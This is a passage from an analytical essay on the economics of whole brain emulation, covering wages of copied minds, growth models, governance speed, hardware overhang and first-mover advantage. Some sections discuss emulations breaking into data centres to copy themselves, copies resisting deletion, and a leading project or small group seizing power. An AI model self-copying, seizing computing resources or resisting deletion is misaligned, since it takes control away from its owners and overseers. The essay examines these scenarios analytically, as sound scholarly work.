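Hanson admits that few people who would make productive emulations would now agree to work for subsistence pay. He expects selection to solve this, because lineages that accept low pay would multiply and investors would look for such people from the start. Even one willing person in a million would amount to about 8,000 people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, worries that employers could ignore the moral objections of 99 percent of people by copying the other one percent.

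A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, thinks it would be easy to find people willing to be copied, since some egoists would not care what happened to a copy. But the copy would be an egoist too, and might refuse to work. Employers would do better to copy people who would accept a hard life themselves.

In a July 2016 post, Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and that humans would choose docile people to copy. Owners could also run a few dozen copies of a mind under life-or-death incentives to learn what it can do, then punish any later copy that did less. To counter the claim that fear produces poor work, he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly because failure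 could mean death.

In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most jobs done by emulations would be complex, and that coercion weakens the motivation such jobs require. The first people scanned would be well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. The scan would destroy their brains, so they would be unlikely to agree to it if they expected to wake up as slaves. He also told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence.

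To support his case, he wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is far too low, since slaves made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860.

Hanson's point about profit holds only if owned workers produce no more than free ones. If fear doubled a copy's output, an owner who paid $1 to run it would get $2 worth of work. His dispute with Caplan therefore depends on whether people do complicated work better under threat, and one Soviet project is too little evidence to settle that. Owners would also have trouble supervising. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, estimated that if a human owner checked on fast workers once a day, the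 workers would experience three or four years between checks.

The answer matters less for wages than for the emulations' welfare. An owner who did not need the lawyer's consent could ignore her $3 minimum and run her copies for $1. If Caplan is right, labour becomes at least as cheap as Hanson predicts, and the argument no longer depends on volunteers.

Alexander agrees that copying would bring wages down to subsistence. He fears that employers could then apply the equivalent of stimulants to selected parts of an emulated brain, or take control of its sense of reward, until the worker never wanted to think about anything except the task. Eventually, firms might make goods only for other firms, serving no human purpose. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make people more productive and that a wandering mind helps them notice hidden problems. This is plausible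 for a manager or a scientist, but less convincing for an hour of routine paperwork, because an employer could run a copy saved when the worker was fresh and attentive.

### Could a lineage hold out for more?

So far the argument has assumed that lineages compete. Hanson does not expect competition to push every wage down to the cost of hardware and utilities. By the time engineers have scanned 1,000 humans and found 1,000 useful small changes to emulated minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of that cost, which means up to $4 an hour in the lawyer's case.

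The most productive lineage would get part of its margin from being the best. In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates that it could take an extra 20 minutes of leisure a day without losing work to the second best, even if the two competed as hard as possible. He calls this an underestimate.

A lineage that pays for training could keep wages higher through contracts that require each copy to hand over a share of its wages, so that no copy could afford to work for bare subsistence. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a single defector would ruin the arrangement, because a copy facing deletion would rather take a lower wage, and its own copies could then undercut everyone else. Hanson answered that lineages without such contracts would go bankrupt because they could not recover the cost of training. That explains why lineages would want the contracts, but enforcing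 them would require courts willing to stop a runaway copy from selling its work, much as courts now stop people from selling pirated software. Even then, the payments might only cover the cost of training and leave the copy no better off.

Suppose one company owned the only emulated lawyer and could copy her freely, while human lawyers kept working for whatever they could get. The company's most profitable price would be about $2 an hour with an elasticity of 2, $7 with an elasticity of 1 and $14 with an elasticity of 0.5. Cheap copying would therefore cause most of the fall from $50 even under a profit-maximising monopoly, and competition between lineages would bring the price down the rest of the way to about $1.

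Only a limit on the number of copies, or a floor on pay, would keep wages near their old level. Hanson accepts that a minimum wage could do this, but expects employers to evade it with hidden copies unless enforcement were draconian. With a minimum wage of $20 an hour, a firm that secretly ran one copy around the clock would save about $166,000 a year.

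## How fast an emulation economy would grow

Copying emulations would lower each worker's pay but let the whole economy grow faster. As long as workers are scarce, each extra machine adds less than the one before. A bakery with ten bakers gains a little from an eleventh oven and nothing from a hundredth. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

Take again an economy whose output is the square root of K × L, where K is capital and L is hours of work. If K doubles while L stays fixed, output rises by only 41 percent. If investors can also buy emulated workers, so that L doubles too, output doubles. They would divide their money between machines and emulations in whatever proportion paid best, and output Y would then be roughly proportional to total capital W, with emulations included:

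Y = B × W,  growth rate = s × B

Here B is the yearly output from a dollar of capital, and s is the share of output that people reinvest. Growth doesn't slow as this economy gets larger. But the equation leaves out land, ores and everything else that factories cannot make.

### Hanson's growth model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson keeps some diminishing returns in order to be cautious. His two main equations are:

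Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour L is human work H plus work U done by machines that can replace people, such as emulations. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. The second equation divides output between consumption C and new capital. P is the price of computers, and a dash marks the rate at which a quantity increases.

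Hanson assumes that new capital is ready at once, that nothing wears out and that interest rates are constant when growth is steady. Technology improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. Investors start buying emulations when these earn as much per dollar as ordinary computers. The growth rate is then:

g = (a + α* × h + γ* × p) / (1 − β − γ*)

General technology improves at rate a, the human population grows at rate h, and computers get cheaper at rate p. Before emulation, α* equals α and γ* equals γ. After emulation, computers do the work of people, so α* falls to zero and γ* rises to α + γ.

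Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35:

Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year

After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 = 45 percent a year

Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Falling computer prices cause nearly all of the acceleration. If prices stopped falling once emulations had arrived, the growth rate in the second line would be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3 percent again.

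The result also depends on how many jobs people keep. If they keep jobs worth a fifth of labour's original share, perhaps because customers prefer human waiters, Hanson finds a doubling time of 27 months. If they keep half, the same formula gives about four years. Raising all three exponents by a fifth shortens the doubling time to less than six months.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In it, reducing the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model has no steady growth rate because growth keeps accelerating. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust any exact figure from this version, and Hanson preferred the cautious version.

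### What monthly doubling would require

Hanson usually describes much faster growth. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he projected a transition of ten years or less, after which the economy would double roughly every month for a year or two. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply output by 4,096, enough for an economy the size of Iceland's to overtake today's world economy.

To double in a month, capital must grow by about 2.3 percent a day. If the owners reinvest all output, the capital stock must produce its own value every 44 days. If they consume half, it must do so every 22 days. In rich countries today, this takes several years.

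With Hanson's main assumptions, the growth model does not produce monthly doubling of the economy. He gets that figure from a separate argument based on history, which would apply even if nobody knew what would cause the next acceleration in growth.

### Three jumps in two million years

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long had compiled most of them, inferring the older ones from population. Hanson described this history as a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

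| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next jump matched one of these three, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The 6.3-year doubling time is shorter than the roughly 19 years world output last took to double because, in this version of the model, industry replaces farming so gradually that the change is still under way. Hanson also fitted a simpler version, in which industry doubles every 15 years and the next mode could double in anything from under three weeks to four years. He preferred the first version, but the simpler one, which allows the four-year doubling time, did better when he gave both only the data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow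 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the first version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

Hanson's popular article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, also overstates the speed of growth, through a slip in arithmetic. Hanson starts from a 15-year doubling time, expects growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and concludes that output would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

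Three past jumps give little basis for predicting the next. Even if all jumps, including the next one, come from the same distribution, the next has only an even chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the three. If we exclude animal brains, which are not an economy, two jumps remain and the chance drops to one in three. The earliest jumps are also the least certain. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

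Growth modes may not come from a common distribution. A critic in Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* objects that they result from particular feedback loops. Farming let people live in towns, store food and trade more, and industry let machines make machines. Those two changes don't determine how much a third would speed up growth.

A model without separate growth modes also fits the same data. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted one in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks. In the median case, world output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman does not take this literally, but thinks it could point to either a great acceleration or a collapse. Earlier curves of this kind give reason for caution. In one from 1960, the human population became infinite on 13 November 2026, and in Hanson's own,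 world output became infinite in 2004.

The growth-mode method has been little better at predicting dates. Hanson's preferred version put the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which past mode he used as a guide. History does support the weaker claim that growth has sped up enormously at least twice and could do so again. In a revised abstract, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

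Hanson argues that no small sector could cause such a jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a few percent, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect nearly the whole economy. This makes copyable labour a good candidate for the next cause of faster growth, but it doesn't show how fast that growth would be.

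### How fast factories could build more factories

The time physical capital takes to reproduce itself is a better guide to the speed of growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis revised in May 2026, uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, that production technology is otherwise unchanged, and that output shifts towards what the economy needs to reproduce itself. Machinery then rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20.

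The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Round-the-clock work with normal stoppages | Factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 | 7 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 14 | 9 |
| Owners consume part of the output | 26 | 15 |

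Before accounting for consumption, output doubles in roughly 9 to 14 months. For output to double monthly, capital would have to reproduce itself about 9 to 14 times faster.

The calculation assumes that the computing hardware for each brain's worth of processing costs about $14,000, but the 20,000 chips that a human emulation might need today would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Emulations would therefore have to become many thousands of times cheaper before the calculation's growth estimates applied to them. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing roughly doubles the doubling time.

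Construction would be a severe obstacle to monthly doubling. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which was exceptionally fast. In an economy that doubled monthly, output would grow 46-fold in that time. If builders spent the money evenly over the 168 days, each dollar would be tied up for 84 days on average before it earned anything. The finished factory would then have to produce its own value about every six and a half days. Even concrete, which engineers usually test for strength after 28 days, would take most of a doubling period to harden.

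Energy would be scarce too. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough capital for an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the world's oil. With a fully electric supply, output would double in 17 to 18 months, not counting construction delays. Sunlight also limits growth on Earth. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the planet receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, 13 doublings would bring it close to that limit, so output could double monthly for only a little over a year.

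Land would slow growth less abruptly. If land earned a tenth of all income and its supply were fixed, a dollar of capital would produce less than half as much after twelve doublings. Emulations could use less land by working in virtual offices, but Hanson expects those who work together to crowd into a few cities with very high rents.

*The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It notes that the world's robots last took six years to double in number, and tentatively suggests that, with present physical technology, robots that built more robots might double in about a year.

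Hanson's estimate of 18 months is close to these figures partly by luck, since he ignores building time and relies on falling computer prices, while the industrial calculation counts building time and holds technology fixed. Emulated engineers might also improve production technology quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the standard model of research, in which a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress. Copying would keep the number of emulated researchers growing, which could shorten the doubling time to well below a year. Known production methods and cheap workers would be enough for a doubling time of about a year, but not for one of a month.

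### Work that cannot speed up

A few slow jobs could hold back everything else. Suppose that X is the amount of work that emulations can expand, H is the amount that they cannot, and output is:

Y = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/H)

If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. If X then grows without limit while H stays at 1, output never exceeds 10. That is 3.3 doublings, so an economy doubling every month could keep up that pace for less than four months. If the slow work started with 1 percent of income instead of 10 percent, the limit would be 100.

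Hanson's model has no such ceiling, because in his equation enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, so human-only jobs only lengthen his doubling time to 27 months. Economists do not know which equation fits an economy with copyable workers. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI labour replace each other, though its developers expect the real pattern to be more complex and to change over time. The model also omits laws that might reserve some work, such as judging cases, for humans.

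Emulations should face fewer of these limits than most machines, since they could do whatever the scanned person could do at a desk. It is less certain that they could do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that people could keep some essential physical jobs indefinitely if machines could not do them at any price, or if the price were high and computing power stopped growing.

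Other work is slow because it depends on slow natural processes. A biologist running at a thousand times human speed would live through 83 years while a cell culture grew for a month. She could use that time to plan her next experiment, but she could not finish the current one sooner. More biologists would help only if they had more laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues similarly that progress in AI research may stall if the number of researchers grows faster than the supply of computers for their experiments.

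Weak demand could also limit growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Nobody would in the fastest-growing economy, because almost all output would be machines, buildings and power stations for making more of the same. Investors would keep ordering them as long as they expected someone to want what they would eventually produce. If human owners lost interest in getting richer, growth would slow, unless emulations or governments had their own uses for the output.

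GDP might also grow more slowly than physical output. If cars became almost free and people spent their money on human actors and nurses, those services would make up a growing share of GDP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore treats the expansion of factories and infrastructure separately from GDP. Physical growth would matter more to a government worried about weapons or pollution.

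### Government at human speed

Treaties take years to negotiate. The conference that wrote the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted from 1973 to 1982, and negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in about 32 months, between 1994 and 1996. The table shows how much an economy would grow during negotiations this long. An economy would not reach the larger figures in the last column, because energy would run short long before then.

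| Process | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that takes one year | 1.05 times | 1.6 times | 4,096 times |
| The test-ban negotiation | 1.13 times | 3.4 times | 4.3 billion times |
| The law of the sea conference | 1.5 times | 64 times | 3 × 10³² times |

If the economy doubled every 18 months, a treaty limiting the number of emulations might be out of date before anyone signed it. Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting limits as shares of world computing capacity instead of fixed numbers. Governments can also act quickly, as the British Parliament did in March 2020 when it passed its emergency coronavirus law within a week. But Parliament could not give every tax, safety rule and treaty that kind of attention, and if the economy doubled monthly, even a week would be about a quarter of the doubling time.

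Emulated officials could work faster. Hanson told io9 that a typical office emulation might run at a thousand times human speed, so that its career fits within one doubling of the economy. At that speed, emulated diplomats could do the nine years of work on the law of the sea in a little over three days. They would have to meet on nearby computers. Hanson estimates that even at 256 times human speed, participants more than about 60 kilometres apart would notice the delay in a virtual meeting. Each government could send copies of its delegation to the same city.

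This depends on hardware that does not yet exist. If emulations ran at five times human speed, about what present chips might allow, the nine years would shrink to 22 months, still longer than an 18-month doubling. Faster thought also would not remove every delay. The test-ban treaty is still not in force thirty years after its signing because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, though their governments have had enough time to think. Inspectors would also have to travel to physical sites, and thinking faster would not shorten the trip.

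The problem is worse for voters, because a democracy cannot replace them with faster people and still be governed by them. Voters need time to hear what officials propose, argue about it and change their minds. Among emulations running at a thousand times human speed, a six-week election campaign would take an hour of human time, so a human could easily miss it. If the emulations waited for human voters or legislators, they would experience the wait as decades.

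Hanson responds to worries about unmanageable change by arguing that growth can only be as fast as people can handle. If every new factory needed a permit from a human committee, growth would slow to the committees' pace. But committees can limit growth this way only where the law requires their consent and builders cannot go elsewhere. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expects fast minds in positions of authority to push slow human committees and regulators aside.

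Humans could instead set general aims and leave the details to emulated officials. If output doubled every 18 months, the economy would grow only 4 percent between monthly reviews, and voters could still correct a bad policy before it had much effect. If output doubled every month, the economy would be twice as large at each review. In either case, an official running at a thousand times human speed would do 83 years of work between reviews.

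## Sudden or gradual arrival, and how far the first mover gets ahead

How soon emulation arrives, how abruptly its effects begin, and how unequally countries share them can vary independently, though people who debate its arrival often conflate them. Emulation might arrive in 2090 and transform the economy within a year, or arrive in 2040 and take thirty years to spread. In either case, one country might control nearly all the emulations, or many countries might have some.

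### Which requirement is met last

Emulation requires a brain scan, models of the brain's cells and a powerful enough computer, so its arrival depends on whichever takes longest to develop. If that is the computer, researchers would probably have emulated mice and other animals already, so the public would have years of warning. The first human emulation would then be slow and cost far more than a human worker. If it cost 100 times a professional's pay and the price of hardware halved every two years, emulation would take about 13 years to become competitive.

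In a 2008 blog post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist James Miller described a group with $300 million that wanted to prove its emulation worked. The group could rent about $3 billion worth of machines for the thousand hours it needed, so the proof would come while hardware was still ten times too expensive for it to buy. Miller expected people and governments to act on the news years before emulations did much work, so politics could change suddenly even if the technology spread gradually.

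If the scan or the cell models took longest, computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and the spare capacity would form a hardware overhang. Suppose hardware had been cheap enough for 20 years before researchers finished the last cell model, and its price had halved every two years. Each dollar would run 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many copies as at the start of those 20 years. A firm could then go from one emulation to a million about as fast as it could copy the files.

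Most technologies improve too steadily to produce a sudden leap. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggests that emulation could be an exception because engineers would be copying a finished design from nature. In the same way, if an advanced civilisation had left its machines in a locked room nearby, slow progress in picking locks would one day produce a huge leap in machinery. Another participant replies that copying a brain and learning from it lie on a continuum, so partial understanding might produce useful results along the way.

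Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely computing power, neuroscience and scanning are each to be the last requirement met. He generated 100,000 scenarios by randomly varying how much detail an emulation needs, how much a project can spend on computing, how fast computers improve, and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. Computing power came last in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With a different set of historical data on computers, neuroscience came last in 51 percent and computing power in 32 percent.

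Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million could run on the day emulation first worked. When computing was the last requirement met, it could run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the number was often below 1,000, but it reached several billion or more in a quarter of the scenarios and 10¹⁶ or more in a tenth. A neuroscience breakthrough could also come with the least warning, because it might follow decades in which the field seemed stuck and governments had stopped watching it.

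Sandberg doubted that the extreme scenarios deserved much weight and described the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses. The model also assumes that memory would be sufficient long before processing power. The hardware estimates from 2025 and 2026 suggest the reverse order, which makes it more likely that computing hardware will be the last requirement met.

None of the three requirements is yet met for a human brain, while for a mouse only the data are missing. The world's AI chips could hold about 2,000 human emulations at the end of 2026, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post written with an AI model's help, projects room for 5,000 a year later. If a scan were completed in 2046, there would be room for about 2 million emulations if the stock of chips had doubled every two years from its 2026 level, or 2 billion if it had doubled every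 year.

If AI systems were already doing profitable work on these chips, emulations would have to outbid those systems for computing time, so even a very large stock of hardware might run few emulations.

### Stolen computers and open research

If slow, expensive computers would make the change gradual, there is a case for developing emulation early. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer the sooner it comes. Governments could bring it sooner by funding scanning and neuroscience, whereas funding faster chips would make the change more sudden. But an early arrival would leave less time to write laws for it.

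Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the number of emulations at the start. Many people's scans would presumably be on file when the cell models were ready, so the first emulations need not all be copies of one or two people. This suggestion partly conflicts with the advice to hurry, because if the cell models come last, computers have had longer to improve, and Sandberg's model then produces its most abrupt arrivals. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if scans come first, then cell models, then affordable computers.

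The danger also depends on whether owners can keep control of their computers. An emulation that broke into a data centre could fill it with copies of itself, which could then break into others. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but they expect it to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

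Early emulations would struggle to steal computing power. Each might need 20,000 chips in constant contact with one another, so machines scattered across the internet could run one only at a small fraction of human speed. To run faster, an emulation would have to take over much of a large data centre, whose owner would probably notice. The risk of theft would grow as emulations needed less hardware.

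Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on security. If computers are secure, publication lets many groups run emulations on their own machines, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead. Publication also helps anyone willing to steal the hardware if computers are insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reason to think computers can be secure, and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software.

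### Hanson and Shulman on the leading project

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson doubted it and used emulation, the case he understood best, to explain why. Shulman replied. Hanson and Shulman both expected emulation to spread quickly once it was cheap and to push wages down to subsistence, but they disagreed about whether power would end up in a few hands.

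In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson argues that the exclusive right to make emulations that cost less than human workers would be worth trillions of dollars. A 1 percent chance of $10 trillion is worth $100 billion, so he expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt costs less than $1 billion. Most would fail, and the others would learn from their mistakes. When one succeeded, investors would pour money into its rivals. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thinks rivals could follow the successful approach and would be at most about a year behind.

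The leader would then have to cut costs, win over regulators and find customers, which might take months or years. The first group to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations, and the first seller might not become the cheapest. Hanson thought the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He saw no way for the leader to go further and take over without a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

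Shulman answered in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the leader would have a better use for its emulations than selling them. Once an emulated engineer cost less than a human one, the project could set its emulations to work on improving emulation. His model is:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the research done so far, measured in researcher-years, and h is the amount of hardware. The efficiency e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, and it rises as research accumulates.

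The outcome depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which nobody knows. Each time the computing power needed to run an emulation halves, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. If the next halving takes twice as much work, it takes the same time as the last one. If it takes three times as much work, each halving takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, each halving takes three-quarters as long. In the model, the project could then complete any number of halvings within four times the time the first one took, so something outside the model would have to stop it.

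In Shulman's argument, a sudden increase in hardware starts the explosion. A government could give a large share of the country's data centres to a project that had made good progress with a few thousand human staff, and the project would then have millions of emulated researchers. This requires a hardware overhang, but with a tenth of the world's AI chips in late 2026, a government could run only 200 emulations. Working round the clock at five times human speed, they would do the work of about 4,000 full-time people, no more than the human staff he had in mind.

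Hanson replied that Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an emulated engineer costs $1 an hour to run and a human engineer earns $50. The leader gives up nearly $50 in rent for every hour it keeps for its own research, so in Hanson's view its research is no cheaper than anyone else's. That is correct if hardware is scarce, or if customers would rent every copy at that price. But a monopolist with plenty of hardware would limit its rentals to keep the price up, so extra copies for its own laboratory would cost it only $1 an hour, while its rivals paid $50.

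Miller added that a promising rival could borrow as much as it needed. Loans would let the rival spend more, but each hour of research would still cost it fifty times what the leader paid. The leader's advantage would last until a second group had cheap emulations, and competition would then bring the price down for everyone. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the leader could keep its methods secret.

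Hanson expected many leaks. Shulman replied that firms often keep technical secrets for months and armies for much longer. He argued that the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, and that it kept them better from Nazi Germany. A staff of loyal copies might leak less. Hanson doubted that a company looking for profitable workers would choose fanatically loyal ones. Shulman thought it unlikely that any government would leave such a company in private hands.

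The leader's head start also depends on how easily a rival could use what it stole. A new rule for how synapses change might fit in an email. A rival that stole the plans for scanning would still have to build the facility, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The leader could therefore expect a longer head start if scanning were the last technology to be developed, unless someone stole the finished scan.

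In a second post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman asked how owners would keep control of their emulations. He imagined a data centre running millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, all specialised in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, the owner plans to delete the Alices and use copies of Bob, who already know the new one. Shulman thought the Alices might resist, and that other emulations who expected the same fate might join them. Owners who could not control their emulations would lose their property, but methods that gave owners control could also let a government build an obedient population and become a singleton.

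Hanson answered that poor societies have often accepted early death and great inequality without becoming totalitarian. He listed ways to prevent revolts, such as replacing obsolete copies gradually, housing them apart, and training each lineage in several skills so that it would survive the loss of one. Shulman then asked him how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use such methods to make itself a singleton. Hanson gave no figure, but compared repossessing an emulation's hardware to repossessing a car, and checking its record for revolts to checking a job candidate's work history. He thought neither came close to producing a totalitarian world regime, and said Shulman had yet to explain how one would come about.

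Shulman's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because control comes in degrees. An employer backed by the police needs much less obedience from a few thousand programmers than a government needs from an army meant to subdue the world.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and one begins to grow rapidly before the other. When the second one starts, the ratio between them is:

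ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

The table assumes that the follower's economy stands still while it waits.

| Lead | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 to 1 | 1.12 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.02 to 1 | 1.26 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.05 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 |

At today's fifteen-year doubling time, a three-month lead puts an economy about 1 percent ahead of an otherwise equal rival, which nobody would notice. At a one-month doubling time, the same lead would make it eight times as large as the rival. The leader's initial size also matters. An eightfold gain would raise a country with 2 percent of world output to 14 percent, and a country with 25 percent to 73 percent.

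Hanson's comparison with Britain therefore depends on which of his growth estimates is right. He allowed that the leader might be up to about a year ahead. If the leader doubled in size every 18 months, as in his cautious model, a year's growth would make it 1.6 times larger. If it doubled every month, as he usually projects, it would become thousands of times larger, far beyond anything Britain achieved. He could reply that the leader would spend much of the year cutting costs and waiting for approval, and would start growing at full speed only when its rivals were close behind.

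Once both economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stops changing. If they double every month, economies of 8 and 1 become 16 and 2, then 32 and 4. The absolute gap widens, which could matter in a war, but the leader's share of the total stays the same and the follower is always three months behind.

A lead also gives the leader time to think. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, recalls that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, four years would give them 4,000 years of work. Salamon sees this as a benefit because the leader could take more care in developing AI. At the five times human speed that present chips might allow, the same lead would give them only 20 years of work, and physical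 experiments would still take as long as they do now.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The ratio between two economies would keep widening if larger economies also grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility for AI. Its argument should carry over to emulation, since in both cases a country can spend its output on more workers, who then produce more output. Forethought illustrates it with this equation, in which Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant:

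Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The growth rate here is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and initially grows by 10 percent a year, while another starts at 1 and initially grows by 5 percent. The ratio of their outputs rises from 2 to 1 at the start to 3 to 1 after five years and 11 to 1 after nine. The larger economy would become infinite after ten years, so the equation must fail before then, but by that time the smaller country could be economically insignificant.

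Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. It notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

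Shared supply chains discourage a leader from breaking away. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and a leader cut off from its suppliers would have to rediscover what they know. Forethought imagines that this might temporarily cut the leader's output to a third of its previous level. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings of output, which means about 24 years at today's pace, less than two and a half years if output doubled every 18 months, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. Dependence on foreign suppliers would therefore restrain a fast-growing leader much less, provided the leader can replace them at all.

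Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology by selling their services abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside any one country, so American AI systems might earn the most by telling German workers how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Emulated engineers could have the same effect.

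Emulation adds another way for secrets to leak, because a rival could steal the saved state of an engineer from the leading project. The rival would get a skilled worker who understood the project's methods, though it might struggle to make her cooperate. Over a network at 10 gigabits a second, a saved state of 1 to 3 petabytes would take 9 to 28 days to transfer, which would give the owner a chance to notice. A thief inside the building could carry the data out on a few dozen large hard disks.

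To keep its lead, a government would have to stop its own firms from making profitable sales, keep out spies and prevent rivals from reverse-engineering its products. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort of this kind. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from an alliance that extended the present export controls on AI chips to outgrow its authoritarian rivals. It could also come from a small group that had seized power.

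Members of such an alliance would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. But a shared ideology might hold the winners together, and a single country could use its government to prevent a split.

Physical limits might help the followers narrow the gap. If each country had to rely on the sunlight and land within its own borders, the leader would run short first. A leader that reached space first could escape this limit, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

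Foreign investment would spread the gains even if production stayed concentrated. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed shared ownership among the things that make people mind less when someone else wins. Suppose the leader's economy produces 8 and the follower's produces 1, but the follower's citizens own 40 percent of the leader's economy. They would receive 3.2 from abroad, raising the follower's income to 4.2 and leaving the leader with 4.8. The computers and factories would still be on the leader's territory, where its government could tax them, seize them or put them to military use.

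## Rivalry between states and the pressure to permit copying

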